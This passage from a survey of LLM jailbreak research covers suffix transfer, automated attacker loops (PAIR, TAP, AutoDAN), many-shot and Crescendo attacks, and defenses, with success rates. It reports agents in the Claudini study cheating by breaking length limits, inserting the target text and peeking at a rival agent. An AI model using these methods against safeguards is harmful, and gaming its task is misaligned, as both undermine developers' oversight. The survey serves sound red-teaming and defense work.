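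The suffixes transferred least well to models trained on comparisons between better and worse replies, as in RLHF. They transferred to many of the other models, most of which had been trained only to imitate examples of good replies, though OpenChat 3.5 was an exception. The models trained by imitation include Vicuna and some that appeared perfectly safe when researchers sent them plain harmful requests. Meade and colleagues concluded that imitation teaches a model to refuse without making the refusal robust.

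That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 also had RLHF training and Meade and colleagues confirmed that the suffixes worked on it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. This pattern fits the idea that Vicuna's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was a partial copy of it.

The two papers disagree less than their titles imply. Zou and colleagues mostly reported results for the best of a few suffixes, or whether any of them worked, which is what matters to an attacker who can keep trying. Meade and colleagues reported averages over repeated runs, which show how reliable the method is, and they didn't deny that transferable suffixes exist. The average is probably more relevant to a company that closes accounts after a few suspicious requests.

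### Why some suffixes transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a test close to the one Zou's team had proposed. They started with 20 open models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts of many kinds, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. Two models score as similar if they group the same questions together, for example if each model's internal activity for a question about sourdough is close to its activity for questions about yeast and ovens. The measure uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't depend on how either model refuses.

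Prompts that worked strongly on one model tended to work on similar models. No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also had good transfer.

The team then deliberately made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added examples of the imitator's own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks from the imitator worked better on the original model after this training than before, as did suffixes the team computed with GCG. The experiment supports the suspicion about Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

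The result is also awkward for companies with closed models, because harmless answers were enough to build a better practice target, and those answers are what the companies sell. Angell and colleagues concluded that developers should rely more on separate classifiers and less on training refusals into the model. They tested the technique only on open models, so they did not show that it works on a commercial system.

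A suffix that works on one model may not transfer to another, even if the two are very similar. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes on open models before and after light defensive fine-tuning and found almost no transfer in either direction, even though the two versions shared most of their weights. Small changes may be enough to stop a suffix from working if they affect the features it depends on.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tested each suffix on the other requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were computed for but worked on others. Similarity of meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer. A much better predictor was how far the suffix moved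 the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with refusal.

Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder target, transferred better to Qwen 2.5, the easier one, than suffixes from Qwen did to Llama. The same measure helped predict success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to analyze.

Knowing this helped an attacker only a little. When Ball and colleagues added the measure to GCG's loss, the share of suffix-request pairs that succeeded on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. The relative gain is large, but the attack still failed almost every time.

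*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why suffixes fail to transfer. In the example it examines, the suffix accounted for 63% of the prompt's influence on the source model but only 35% on the target model, where the harmful words regained influence.

Too much optimization may also make suffixes transfer less well. Zou and colleagues found that success on closed models rose during the first half of a run and then fell, while the loss on the open models kept improving slightly. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defense against transferred attacks, reports a similar pattern when suffixes are reused for other requests on the same model. Suffixes with a high final loss, which had failed by GCG's own measure, worked on 71% of other requests, compared with 46% for those with a low loss. This comparison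 used only 15 suffixes. The likely explanation is that a long search overfits the suffix to accidental details of one prompt or model.

### The first defenses and their costs

A suffix full of gibberish should be easy to spot. By September 2023, Jain and colleagues had tested several simple defenses against GCG, and the simplest of them looked for improbable text. A language model can score any passage by its perplexity, which is high when the model finds each next token surprising:

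log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens. If every token in a sentence had a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity would be 20. For a string of unrelated fragments it could run into the thousands.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in their test set, since they meant the filter to catch suffixes and relied on the model to refuse plain requests. The filter caught nearly every request with a suffix. It also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions, and a stricter version that checked the prompt in short sections flagged about 9%. Real users paste in error messages, part numbers and half-finished code, so a company could hardly reject every prompt that looked improbable. The team thought the filter would be more useful for choosing which prompts to examine more closely.

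An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and probable. The researchers expected this to be easy, based on experience with images, but found it hard when they tried it with GCG. Their best adaptive attack got past the stricter filter about a third of the time. The filter is weaker against jailbreaks in fluent English, which have low perplexity to begin with and which language models could soon write automatically.

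In a paraphrasing defense, another model rewords the prompt before it reaches the chatbot. This usually preserves the meaning of an ordinary request but destroys the precise string of fragments in an adversarial suffix. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | No suffix | Suffix | Suffix, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 31 | 96 | 33 |
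| Alpaca | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with nearly everything even without the suffix. The small improvement there came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful request.

Paraphrasing prompts lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10 to 15% on a standard test. Some of that loss was avoidable, since ChatGPT occasionally answered the question instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. But exact wording often matters in a prompt, as when a user asks for a correction to a line of a poem. The team also showed that a suffix can survive paraphrasing if the attacker has the paraphrasing model's weights. Keeping those weights secret should make this considerably harder.

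A milder defense leaves the wording alone but splits the text into smaller tokens than usual, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This cut the suffixes' success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But it also raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, apparently because the model had learned to refuse them only when they were split in the usual way. This looks like a small case of the mismatched generalization Wei and colleagues had described two months earlier.

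The remaining option was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to respond correctly. This is the strongest known defense for image classifiers. It was impractical against GCG because finding one suffix took hours and many thousands of runs of the model, about five or six orders of magnitude more work than an attack on an image. Jain and colleagues instead trained the model on the human-written attacks from Ganguli and colleagues' study, but it still complied with 95% or 96% of requests that carried a suffix. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers, it repeated a single word in reply to almost anything.

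This result showed that training against human attackers doesn't prepare a model for automated ones. It was not a fair test of adversarial training, because the model never saw an optimized suffix during training. GCG's heavy use of computation also helped defenders, since a defense that multiplies the computation an attack needs is more useful when the attack already needs a lot. The team warned that better optimizers could remove this advantage.

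### Optimizers written by AI agents

Researchers published dozens of refinements to GCG over the next three years. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to develop new ones. The agent, in most runs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received code for more than 30 existing methods and their results. It proposed a new optimizer, wrote the program, ran it within a fixed computing budget and studied the outcome, repeating this cycle about 100 times. The agent produced a better search program, and that program, rather than the agent itself, generated the suffixes.

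In the main experiment, the optimizers had to make a model output ten random tokens. Clever phrasing helps little with a meaningless target, so the task measures how well they search. On one open model, Qwen 2.5, the best human-designed method reached an average loss of 3.78. Automatically tuning the existing methods' settings lowered this to 1.70, and the agent's best program reached 0.12. The ranking was the same on targets the agent had not seen, which suggests the improvement was real.

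The programs also worked on problems the agent had not designed them for. They succeeded in every prompt injection test against a large open model that Meta had trained to resist such attacks, while the best earlier automated method succeeded in 82% after tuning. In a separate run, the agent's programs got harmful queries past an open-weight safeguard model from OpenAI up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

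The same search program worked on new targets in these tests, but it needed each target's weights to compute new suffixes. *Claudini* is therefore evidence that open models and open classifiers are easier to attack than earlier tests implied, but it doesn't show that a suffix computed on one model will work on another.

Most of the progress came from recombining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Earlier human work mattered a great deal. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss was 2.12, which beat every human-designed method in its original form but not the best of them after tuning. GPT-5.5 did much worse under the same conditions and mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

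The agents also cheated. Once Claude ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and searched for random starting points that happened to score well, which raised its score without making the attack better on new targets. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could put the target text into the input, and in another run it looked up what a rival agent was doing on the same computers. People had to intervene, so the process was not fully automatic.

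Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with open weights, did about as well as Claude. A company can stop its own agents from doing this kind of work, but it can't control an open model that someone runs privately. *Claudini* concludes that defenders shouldn't give much weight to a claim of robustness until the defense has survived an automated search of this kind. The 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that GCG could not easily evade a perplexity filter is also less reassuring now, because GCG is a much weaker optimizer than the ones now available.

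### Closed models in 2026

Better optimizers have not clearly made suffixes transfer to recent closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves on GCG, computed a universal suffix on Vicuna that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Google's Gemini, the suffix succeeded more often than those from earlier methods, but its success rates were still low. The pattern is nearly the same as in 2023, when suffixes computed on Vicuna also worked best on the model Vicuna had been trained to imitate.

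The choice of source model still matters. *Snare* found that suffixes from Llama 3 transferred best to models with other designs. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes from three newer open models and tested its output on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. On GPT-4o, the competing method's success depended heavily on which models its suffixes came from. A closed model that mostly resists suffixes from one source model may therefore still be vulnerable to suffixes from another.

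The most informative test on more recent systems concerns prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to find text that would make an AI agent carry out an attacker's instruction, such as sending a message. They computed the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept the cases in which the attack worked, and tried those strings on seven other models. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the action, so the results did not depend on a judge model.

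Strings meant to work across many tasks succeeded 48% of the time on the source model. They kept much of their effect on other Qwen models, succeeding 36% of the time on one eight times the size and 30% on a far larger one. They mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family. Their success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and highest on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7%.

These figures are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, since ignoring a hidden instruction is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. The source model was also very small, and according to Angell and colleagues, a closer imitation of the target should have done better. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Still, as in the results on refusals, suffixes transferred well between closely related models and badly to the strongest closed models.

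GCG's gradients may add little in this setting. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient shortlist with random swaps on two groups of tasks, the attack succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the standard version. In another attack, which needed no access to the weights, a language model wrote the hidden instructions in ordinary English and revised them after each failure. This attack worked 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for GCG. On GPT-5 it worked about 5% of the time, but over repeated attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks.

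## From October 2023: language models that write jailbreaks

GCG needs either access to a model's weights or a suffix that happens to transfer from another model, and a perplexity filter catches most of its gibberish suffixes. A jailbreak in ordinary English avoids both problems, but people had to write such prompts by hand. In October 2023, two research teams used language models to automate much of that work.

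### PAIR: an attacker, a target and a judge

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It has the same three parts as the 2022 design by Perez and colleagues, but the attacker works on one chosen request at a time and its weights never change. It improves only by reading what has happened so far:

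1. The attacker model receives a harmful request, with general guidance on persuasion, and writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the prompt, answer and verdict go back to the attacker, which assesses the attempt and writes a new prompt.

If the target refuses to write a fake doctor's note because the note would deceive an employer, the attacker receives that objection and can write a prompt that answers it.

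The team tried PAIR on 100 harmful requests, with at most 90 queries to the target for each.

| Target | Requests jailbroken | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 24 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 14 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – |

GCG needed about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% of requests with Vicuna. A PAIR jailbreak of Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while GCG took nearly two hours on a data-center chip.

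The query averages count only the successes. An attacker can't tell in advance which requests will fail, and every failure uses up all 90 queries. Counting failures, GPT-4 took about 120 queries per jailbreak and Claude 1 nearly 3,000. GPT-4's total is still tiny next to GCG's, but Claude 1's would be hard to hide on a monitored account.

A perplexity filter cut the success rate of GCG's suffixes on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but lowered the rate for PAIR's readable prompts only from 88% to 81%. Prompts that PAIR found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's suffixes. Chao and colleagues suggest that persuasive stories exploit weaknesses that many models share because their training data is similar.

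Refinement mattered less than the method's name implies. Most successes came from the first or second prompt in a conversation, and in very long conversations the attacker kept repeating itself. When the team tried three styles of persuasion separately, role-play alone produced 82 jailbreaks on Vicuna, almost as many as all three together. PAIR was therefore largely a fast way to produce the kind of prompt forum users had been writing since DAN.

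GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker than the much smaller Vicuna, probably in part because of GPT-3.5's own safety training.

### Branching and breeding

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR that December. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes several variations of a prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, the target answers the rest, and the highest-scoring prompts become the starting points for the next round. PAIR corresponds roughly to a single branch of this tree.

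On GPT-4, TAP succeeded with 90% of requests and used about 29 queries for each, compared with 60% and 38 queries for the best earlier method. The team also tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with each new part removed in turn. With only one variation per round, success fell from 84% to 48%. Without discarding prompts early, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Prompts discarded early also never appear in a company's logs, which helps an attacker the company may be watching.

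*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds each new generation from the better ones. It started from a hand-written prompt in the style of DAN and had a language model reword it many times. Each version's score was GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so prompts that made an agreeable opening more likely scored higher. The best prompts passed unchanged into the next generation. To produce the rest, the software chose parents at random, favouring high scores, much as Perez and colleagues had drawn their examples. It then swapped sentences between parents and had the language model reword some of the results. It also replaced words with near-synonyms that had appeared in high-scoring prompts.

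On Llama 2, the original hand-written prompt worked for only 2% of requests, GCG for 45% and AutoDAN for 61%. A perplexity filter reduced GCG to zero and had no effect on AutoDAN. Prompts that AutoDAN evolved on Llama 2 worked on GPT-3.5 66% of the time, compared with 17% for GCG. AutoDAN scores prompts using the target's token probabilities, so it needs white-box access to the target unless prompts evolved on another model happen to transfer. Prompts evolved on Vicuna worked on Llama 2 only 6% of the time.

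The old hand-written prompt was still a useful starting point for the search, though it had almost stopped working by itself. In a basic version of the search, starting from that prompt instead of a plain instruction raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 27% to 42%.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

PAIR and TAP search for one prompt that works on one request. A developer who wants to fix a model needs to know the many different ways it fails, and an attacker model trained only to succeed is bad at finding them.

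Suppose an attacker model can generate two kinds of question, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 80% of the time. Its average reward is 0.9 if it generates only the first kind and 0.85 if it alternates between them. Training on success alone therefore pushes it towards the first kind, although the second would reveal a separate flaw. This is how the attacker in the 2022 DeepMind study came to use the word "invisible" in most of its questions.

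That study's remedy was a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out a weakness in this: the starting model may be a poor red-teamer, and the penalty holds the attacker close to it. The paper adds two more terms:

reward = success − β × (distance from starting model) + (entropy bonus) + Σ λᵢ × (novelty i)

The entropy bonus is larger when the attacker spreads its probability over many questions. The novelty terms measure how much a question differs from earlier ones, so they shrink when the attacker repeats itself. In the example, once the first kind of question was no longer novel, a novelty bonus of 0.2 would raise the value of the second kind to 1.0, and the attacker would switch to it.

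This helps only partly. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that such rewards encourage variety early in training and then lose their effect. In *Active Attacks* (2025), attackers with these improvements still converged on a single category of harm, even when their wording varied. *Active Attacks* therefore repeatedly trains the target to resist the attacks found so far, so that they stop earning a reward and the attacker has to look for different ones. Its attacker found working prompts in 6 of 11 categories.

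*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from OpenAI, instead first generates a varied list of goals, each with its own test of success, and then trains the attacker to meet whichever goal it is given. Repeating an attack that worked before gets no reward if it fails the test for the current goal.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) generated varied prompts without training the attacker. Their software fills a grid that has ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds the best prompt so far for one combination, such as fraud by role-play. At each step, a language model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to suit another. A judge compares the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the prompt already in that second cell,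 and the prompt that produced the more harmful answer is kept there. A very effective prompt can't replace those in other cells because it competes only within its own.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Prompts with different labels could still be similar, since one prompt can fit several cells with minor changes. When the team removed a rule that rejected rewrites too similar to their source, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike.

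The 92% also overstates what the method could get from these models, because the software chose what to ask for. When the team gave it 100 specific harmful tasks, it succeeded on 7 according to one judge model and 41 according to another. PAIR did worse with the same language model writing the prompts, succeeding on 1 and 11 respectively.

*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticizes the original for keeping only one prompt per cell and for relying on slow comparisons between pairs of answers. Samvelyan and colleagues used comparisons because a score on a fixed scale eventually reaches its maximum, after which a better prompt can't score higher.

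### Attackers that plan

In PAIR, each prompt starts a new conversation with the target. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) let the attacker converse with the target for ten turns. The attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem in private notes before they reply, so they could plan their approach while keeping it hidden from the target. Each attacker received one set of instructions and then worked without human help.

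The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. They tried to get nine target models to comply with 70 harmful requests about subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Three judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

The study's headline success rate is 97%, which sounds like near-certain success in any given conversation but means something weaker. For 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got the top score from at least one target. The results for individual targets are more informative, although they too count a request if any of the four attackers succeeded:

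| Target | Requests with a top-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet resisted all but two requests. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them. The conversations clearly helped the attacks, though they also gave each target many more chances to fail.

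The attackers differed almost as much as the targets. DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, and Qwen3 did so on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or dropped its role and began to defend against the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified that it had succeeded and stopped on ethical grounds. The most common tactics were flattery and claims of an educational purpose, and most of the tactics were already in the instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond that. Their main result is that one page of instructions and an ordinary commercial model did work that had previously needed skilled people or elaborate software.

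### The gap between attacker and target

The team worried about what it called "alignment regression", in which each new generation of models can break the safeguards of the last. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured something close to this. They trained 22 open models to stop refusing, so that the models would agree to act as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used PAIR, TAP and two other methods, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

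As a measure of ability they took scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the gap between them is

gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

and for a typical target the success rate s follows

log(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

This gives an S-shaped curve. When the attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and the attacker succeeds about 31% of the time. An attacker with a score of 80% should succeed 71% of the time against a target with a score of 60%, but an attacker with 60% should succeed only 8% of the time against a target with 80%.

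From this curve, Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers, whose ability is roughly fixed, will become less effective as models improve. A deployed model's ability is also fixed, so it becomes easier to attack each time someone releases a stronger open model. Attacking models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects like psychology than in science and engineering, which fits the idea that these attacks depend on persuasion.

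However, general ability is only a proxy for resistance to jailbreaks. Four early Llama models were far more robust than the curve predicted. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and Meta appears to have trained the small Llama 3 against attacks. Later Llama models were about as robust as predicted. Deliberate safety work can therefore outweigh a large capability gap, at least for a while. The forecast for human attackers is also uncertain, because a person can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, while these model attackers started afresh each time.

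### How the 2026 models fare

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on Anthropic's models. The first round, in June 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and a later round added Fable 5.1. The attackers were uncensored open models with about 30 billion weights. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

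| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (some categories only) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and DAN-style role-play | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |

The fixed disguises, which had worked well on GPT-4 in 2023, had almost stopped working. An attacker that could respond to refusals still succeeded, usually early. With TAP, the first round of prompts produced more successes than any later round, much as in the original tests of PAIR.

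The newest model did worst, but part of the difference comes from how often each model replied. Fable 5 answered 56% of the prompts in the TAP and rewording tests, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP prompts that got an answer, the success rates were close, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The raw rates are the better measure of how well each model was protected, because an empty reply is no use to an attacker. The rates among answered prompts better show what happens when a model does reply.

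Persuasive rewording succeeded on 9.5% of the prompts Fable 5.1 answered and 0.7% of those Fable 5 answered, so unanswered prompts can't explain the difference. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of it, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where success rates against both Fable models were near zero, while Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation. All these rates are for models without the filters and monitoring that would surround them in production.

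PAIR and TAP date from 2023, and developers have had years to prepare for them. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) let the methods themselves change. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and gave them to an AI agent, which revised single programs, combined parts of two, or wrote new ones. The agent ran each candidate against four target models, read the full record of each run, and kept the program if it beat the ones it came from. *Claudini* had done something similar for suffix optimizers, but *RedDarwin* needed only the targets' inputs and outputs.

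Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The agent had tuned the programs on the same requests and models used for these scores, so tests on new ones are a better guide. On 50 new requests to three models that the agent had never attacked, a selection of the best revised programs succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 38% for the best originals. As with AutoDAN's starting prompt, revision made a patched attack work again, raising its success rate from 0.5% to 60.5%.

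No single program was best everywhere. One succeeded 96.5% of the time during development but only 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a final test, agents could choose among the programs for each request and adjust them, with at most ten queries to the target. The agents succeeded on all 50 requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, on 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and on 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are far higher than Franco's, but the two studies tested different models with different requests and judges. The attackers in *RedDarwin* could also switch methods after a failure. A low success rate for a fixed list of old methods is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist someone who keeps developing new ones.

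### Training on the attacks

Developers can run the same loops on their own models and train on the results. Samvelyan and colleagues collected 1,500 prompts that their grid search had found against Llama 2, had a larger model write safe refusals to most of them, and trained Llama 2 on those pairs. The success rate of the remaining prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little loss of general ability. When the team ran the search again on the trained model, it reached a 39% success rate, less than half the original. That figure is closer to what a new attacker would find, because the 0.3% covers only attacks the developer already has.

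When this cycle runs continuously, it becomes self-play, in which the attacker and defender train against each other. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and the defender for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another.

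In early versions with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks, which was already a known problem. Training against many defenders with different strengths reduced this repetition because the attacker had to probe each one for its particular weakness.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a set of test scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded against the finished model less than 4% of the time, and earlier models had done progressively worse. It had also found more working attacks on an older model in those scenarios than human red-teamers had. GPT-Red practiced on jailbreaks too, but the attacks used in both the training and these tests were prompt injections. Three months later, *RedDarwin* jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on every request. In OpenAI's own tests, its GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better.

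The loop favors defenders while a model is in training, because they can query it without limit, see its token probabilities, and change its weights when an attack works. After release it favors attackers, who can keep searching while the weights stay the same and need only one method that works. Attackers also benefit from every better open model and every published attack. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did from adversarial training, and they advise companies to retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model.

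## 2024: long prompts, long conversations and repeated attempts

In 2024 researchers described three attacks that do not need the clever wording that PAIR, TAP and their successors search for. The first fills a long prompt with examples of a chatbot complying, the second works up to a forbidden request gradually over a conversation, and the third sends slight variations of one request until the chatbot complies. A safety test that sends each request once, on its own, does not detect any of these attacks.

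### Many-shot jailbreaking

At the start of 2023, a typical model could read about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly a long essay. A year later, some could read a million or more. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Anthropic, showed that the extra room helps attackers. The attacker writes a fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five such examples but worked consistently with 256, on several kinds of task including insulting the user and writing deceitful content.

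The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists English words, each followed by its Welsh translation, the model will translate the next word on the list. In a many-shot prompt, the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, so the model tends to comply with the next one. As examples are added, the attack improves along the same kind of curve as performance on harmless tasks, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove that both rely on the same mechanism inside the model.

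The curve is a power law:

−log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, α sets how quickly examples change that, and K is a floor. If the answer is a single word and C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, then the probability of the harmful answer is 0.03% with one example, 14% with 16 and 61% with 256.

Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. In the example, doubling C to 16 cuts the probability after one example to about one in nine million, but an attacker can still get back to 61% by using 1,024 examples instead of 256.

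Anil and colleagues also trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested them with up to 30. The training again made a harmful answer less likely at the outset, but it didn't stop the model from learning from the prompt. Removing that ability altogether would deprive users of something they want. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, says this kind of training merely delayed the jailbreak.

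Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster from examples, so they needed fewer of them.

An attacker doesn't need examples on the subject of the real request. When the team asked for deceptive content, examples from the discrimination category alone failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. This matters because someone who wants dangerous information presumably can't supply a hundred correct samples of it.

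A test with bare requests measures only how a model responds when the prompt contains no examples. Two models could both refuse every such request and still differ greatly in how quickly their resistance falls as examples are added. A developer should therefore test at several prompt lengths and report the slope of the curve. The probability of a harmful answer is more useful here than the attack's success rate, because it reveals a trend before any attack has worked. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B and notes that the trend can also be used to predict how a model would respond to more examples than fit in its context window.

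Limiting the length of prompts would stop the attack, but it would also keep users from submitting long prompts for ordinary work. Changing the prompt before the model reads it worked better than training did. Adding a warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, whereas adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. The 2% is encouraging, but the attack was not adapted to get around the warning, and the team did not measure the warning's effect on ordinary answers.

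### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft described a multi-turn attack called Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The user opens with an innocent question on a related subject and then builds on the model's replies. Someone who wants a fake doctor's note might ask what employers expect such notes to contain, then ask for a typical layout, and finally ask the chatbot to fill in a name and a date. The researchers compare this to a salesman getting a foot in the door.

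They tested the idea on Llama 2 with the mild goal of getting it to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The user asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of one particular word, and then for a paragraph using "it". The model had a 99.9% chance of starting its last reply with agreement. Without the first request, the chance was 17.3%. When the user kept the first two requests but named the word in the final message instead of writing "it", the chance fell below 1%.

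So the model was far more likely to build on its own text than to do what the user spelled out. A filter that reads only the final message would not flag that message either.

The team then had GPT-4 conduct such conversations automatically. The table compares this automated attack with two others across 50 harmful tasks, with ten runs of each attack per task.

| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one run | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one run |
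|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 40% | 76% | 33% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37% | 86% | 35% | 88% |
| Crescendo | 56% | 98% | 83% | 100% |

The many-shot figures probably understate how effective that attack is, because the team had to take its examples from another dataset and used only about 100 of them on GPT-4. The gap between the average run and the best of ten is large for every attack in the table, so testing each task once would have made GPT-4 look far safer from Crescendo than it was.

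Most successful Crescendo conversations took fewer than five turns. The attack also benefited from how its software handled refusals. When the target refused a question, the software deleted that question from the conversation and tried a different one, so the target's context contained no record of the refusal. Account monitoring could still detect these refusals.

Surrounding every message with reminders to behave ethically reduced Crescendo's success on the harder tasks but made little difference on others. Russinovich and colleagues recommend training models on multi-turn attacks and filtering outputs as well as inputs. Their manual tests support filtering outputs, since Gemini Pro complied with all ten tasks but in two cases a filter on Google's website reacted to the answer.

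### Human testers against published defenses

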